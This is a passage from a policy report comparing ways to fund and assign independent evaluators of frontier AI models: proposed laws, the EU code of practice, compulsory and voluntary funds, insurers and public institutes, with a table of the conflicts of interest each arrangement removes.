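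Neither federal proposal had passed by October 2026. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so if the FRONTIER AI Act hasn't passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic has also proposed its own draft bill to Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act under this bill only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic helped write this threshold and would be among the companies that evaluators test against it.

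The Illinois audits might never begin, because the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers and the Great American AI Act would override some of them. Kalkar and colleagues, citing news coverage from late September 2026, report that the administration and leading developers have instead endorsed a "voluntary accord". They say the accord lets developers keep choosing and paying their own evaluators, and they worry that this will weaken independent verification.

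### The European code of practice

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on sale. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers that follow the code comply with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not, according to Brundage and colleagues. Fortune reported that some people read the code and the Act as implying a need for what are essentially independent auditors.

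The code exempts developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. This is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer that doesn't want an outside test a reason not to search hard. Because the developer also runs the search, it keeps much of the choice it has today.

### A compulsory fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most complete plan for replacing this system. A law would require developers to pay into a common fund in advance, with fees based on how much evaluation their models need. A separate body would license evaluators. The fund's administrator would invite licensed evaluators to bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and how.

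A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow conflict-of-interest rules would choose among the bids. It would first reject any that fell short on expertise, methods or security, then compare prices among the rest. If several evaluators qualified, they could take turns. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a necessary skill, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

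The fund would pay the evaluator for completing stages of the work, whatever it found. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying more for finding more failures, so evaluators wouldn't profit from alarming results. The developer couldn't dismiss the evaluator. The licensing body could inspect a sample of the evaluator's work and then stop its new assignments or take away its licence. The developer and the licensing body would see the full report, regulators and courts could see it where necessary, and the public would get a summary. The fund's administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward evaluators for reaching particular conclusions.

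Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The Gujarat experiment used similar rechecks but assigned auditors at random. Kalkar and colleagues prefer expert selection, which should bring in more relevant skills but gives the committee more power.

The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite show that a government can collect the money, but not that a committee can assign evaluators well. American public companies must pay fees to the PCAOB, but these fund the oversight of auditors, and the companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992 and can't choose another reviewer, but they run or commission the trials that the FDA reviews.

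The most serious objection to a single fund is probably that developers could capture it. They would have one fund to influence instead of many evaluators, and they could lobby over its budget, rules and committee members. Kalkar and colleagues would bar developers and evaluators from governing the fund and have a public body approve its budget. They also point out that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, colleagues and views about AI. A committee of experts drawn from these circles could be sympathetic to developers without any developer paying it. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the proposal, since some of them work for evaluation organisations that such a fund might pay.

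Cost is a weaker objection. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could greatly expand the field. For example, a 0.1% levy on developers' combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than the £66 million the UK AI Security Institute reported as its annual funding.

Finding people with the right expertise would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced models. If five developers each needed two audits a year, and each audit took 20 people three months, the work would fill 50 full-time jobs (10 × 20 × 0.25). That total seems manageable, but only some of those few hundred people know virology or can attack a well-defended network, and developers want to hire them too. If a field has only two qualified evaluators,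 the committee has little choice and might hesitate to punish either for poor work.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a bank or other firm and choose the reviewer, while the firm pays. It can also let the firm choose, but this loses most of the benefit. An AI regulator could choose the evaluator and have the developer pay, without setting up a fund. In the laboratory experiment on supplier audits, a fee alone didn't make auditors more lenient, which gives some reason to think this arrangement would help.

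### A voluntary industry fund

Developers could also start a fund without waiting for a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. The article argues that charitable support is too unpredictable and too small to pay for the testing that advanced models need.

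The developers would pay, but the fund's founding rules would have to specify who chooses evaluators, who can dismiss them and who sees their reports. If the Forum made these decisions, the developers would still be choosing their own evaluators, but together instead of separately. This would help a little, because a single developer would find it harder to drop an evaluator it disliked, and its rivals might not want to protect it from criticism. But all the developers might prefer evaluators who ask for little access and write mild reports.

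Independent trustees would be better. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust it can't revoke. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and nobody can end one without the trustees' agreement. This protects individual members well, but the board as a whole still depends on Meta to add more money, so it has some reason to avoid conclusions that would make Meta want to close it.

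An AI fund with several contributors would depend less on any one of them. If five developers contributed equally and one left in anger, the fund would lose 20% of its income. The prospect of that loss may make its managers nervous about assigning an evaluator known for harsh reports. Developers could also refuse to join, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out.

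### Insurers

If a developer bought insurance against harm caused by its models, the insurer could hire an evaluator before setting the price. The insurer would choose and pay the evaluator and could dismiss it, though the developer would bear much of the cost through its premiums. The insurer would see the report and might share it with the developer, but would have little reason to publish it, because rival insurers could then use it for free.

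Brundage and colleagues regard insurers as natural clients for auditors because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Developers could look for a lenient insurer, as they can now look for a lenient evaluator, but an insurer that is too lenient eventually has to pay the resulting claims.

This incentive works best for harms that are fairly common and not too large. Insurance policies usually cap payouts. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish the two. Insurers also have few past claims from which to price a rare catastrophe. Some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no reason to test for those risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these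 requests quickly.

### Government testing

Taxpayers fund a public institute, which chooses its own staff and methods. Developers can't dismiss it, though ministers can cut its budget or change its priorities. The institute and the developer usually see the full results. Brundage and colleagues found that governments seldom publish much about these tests, though the UK AI Security Institute publishes more than most.

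Governments can also divide the work with private firms. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement with the US institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government helps create the tests and Scale runs them. A developer that uses the service can choose whether to share its results with the government, so it could withhold a bad one. Scale argues that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities of their own. This is a fair point, but Scale has a financial interest in making it because it sells testing services.

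The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Keeping the data secret improves the test regardless of who pays for it.

The main objection to government testing is political pressure. A government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that delays a release. Officials could also use testing to punish a company they dislike. Kalkar and colleagues suggest keeping the body that licenses evaluators at a distance from government, partly to protect it from political changes and partly because public pay limits would make it hard to hire experts. The same problems affect an institute that does the testing itself.

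### Which pressures each arrangement removes

The table compares the arrangements by whether they end the developer's payments to its evaluator, the evaluator's hope of repeat business, and the evaluator's dependence on the developer for access. The entries are judgements based on how each arrangement is supposed to work, since nobody has tried most of them on AI.

| Arrangement | Fee from the developer | Repeat business | Access dependence |
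|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Illinois audits | Remains | Remains | Reduced by a legal right to documents |
| Donors pay, developer invites | Removed, apart from free use of models | Little money at stake, but the developer controls invitations | Remains |
| Compulsory fund | Removed | Removed, unless developers influence the committee | Removed if someone can order the developer to give access |
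| Regulator chooses, developer pays | Remains | Mostly removed | Depends on the regulator's powers |
| Voluntary fund | Reduced | Reduced | Remains |
| Insurer chooses and pays | Removed | The evaluator has to please the insurer instead | Reduced while the developer needs insurance |
| Public institute | Removed | Removed | Remains where developers can refuse |

Changing who pays does little to improve evaluators' access. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, notes that how much access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let the evaluator say what information it needs and have the licensing body check that the request is proportionate. If the developer still refused, an arbitrator could make a binding decision. Of the plans described here, theirs deals most fully with fees, repeat business and access, but it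 also needs the most new institutions.

Under all of these payment arrangements, even a public fund, an evaluator may still hope to work for the developer one day, probably for much more money. Cooling-off periods address this conflict of interest directly, but they also make evaluation a less attractive career for the few people qualified to do it.
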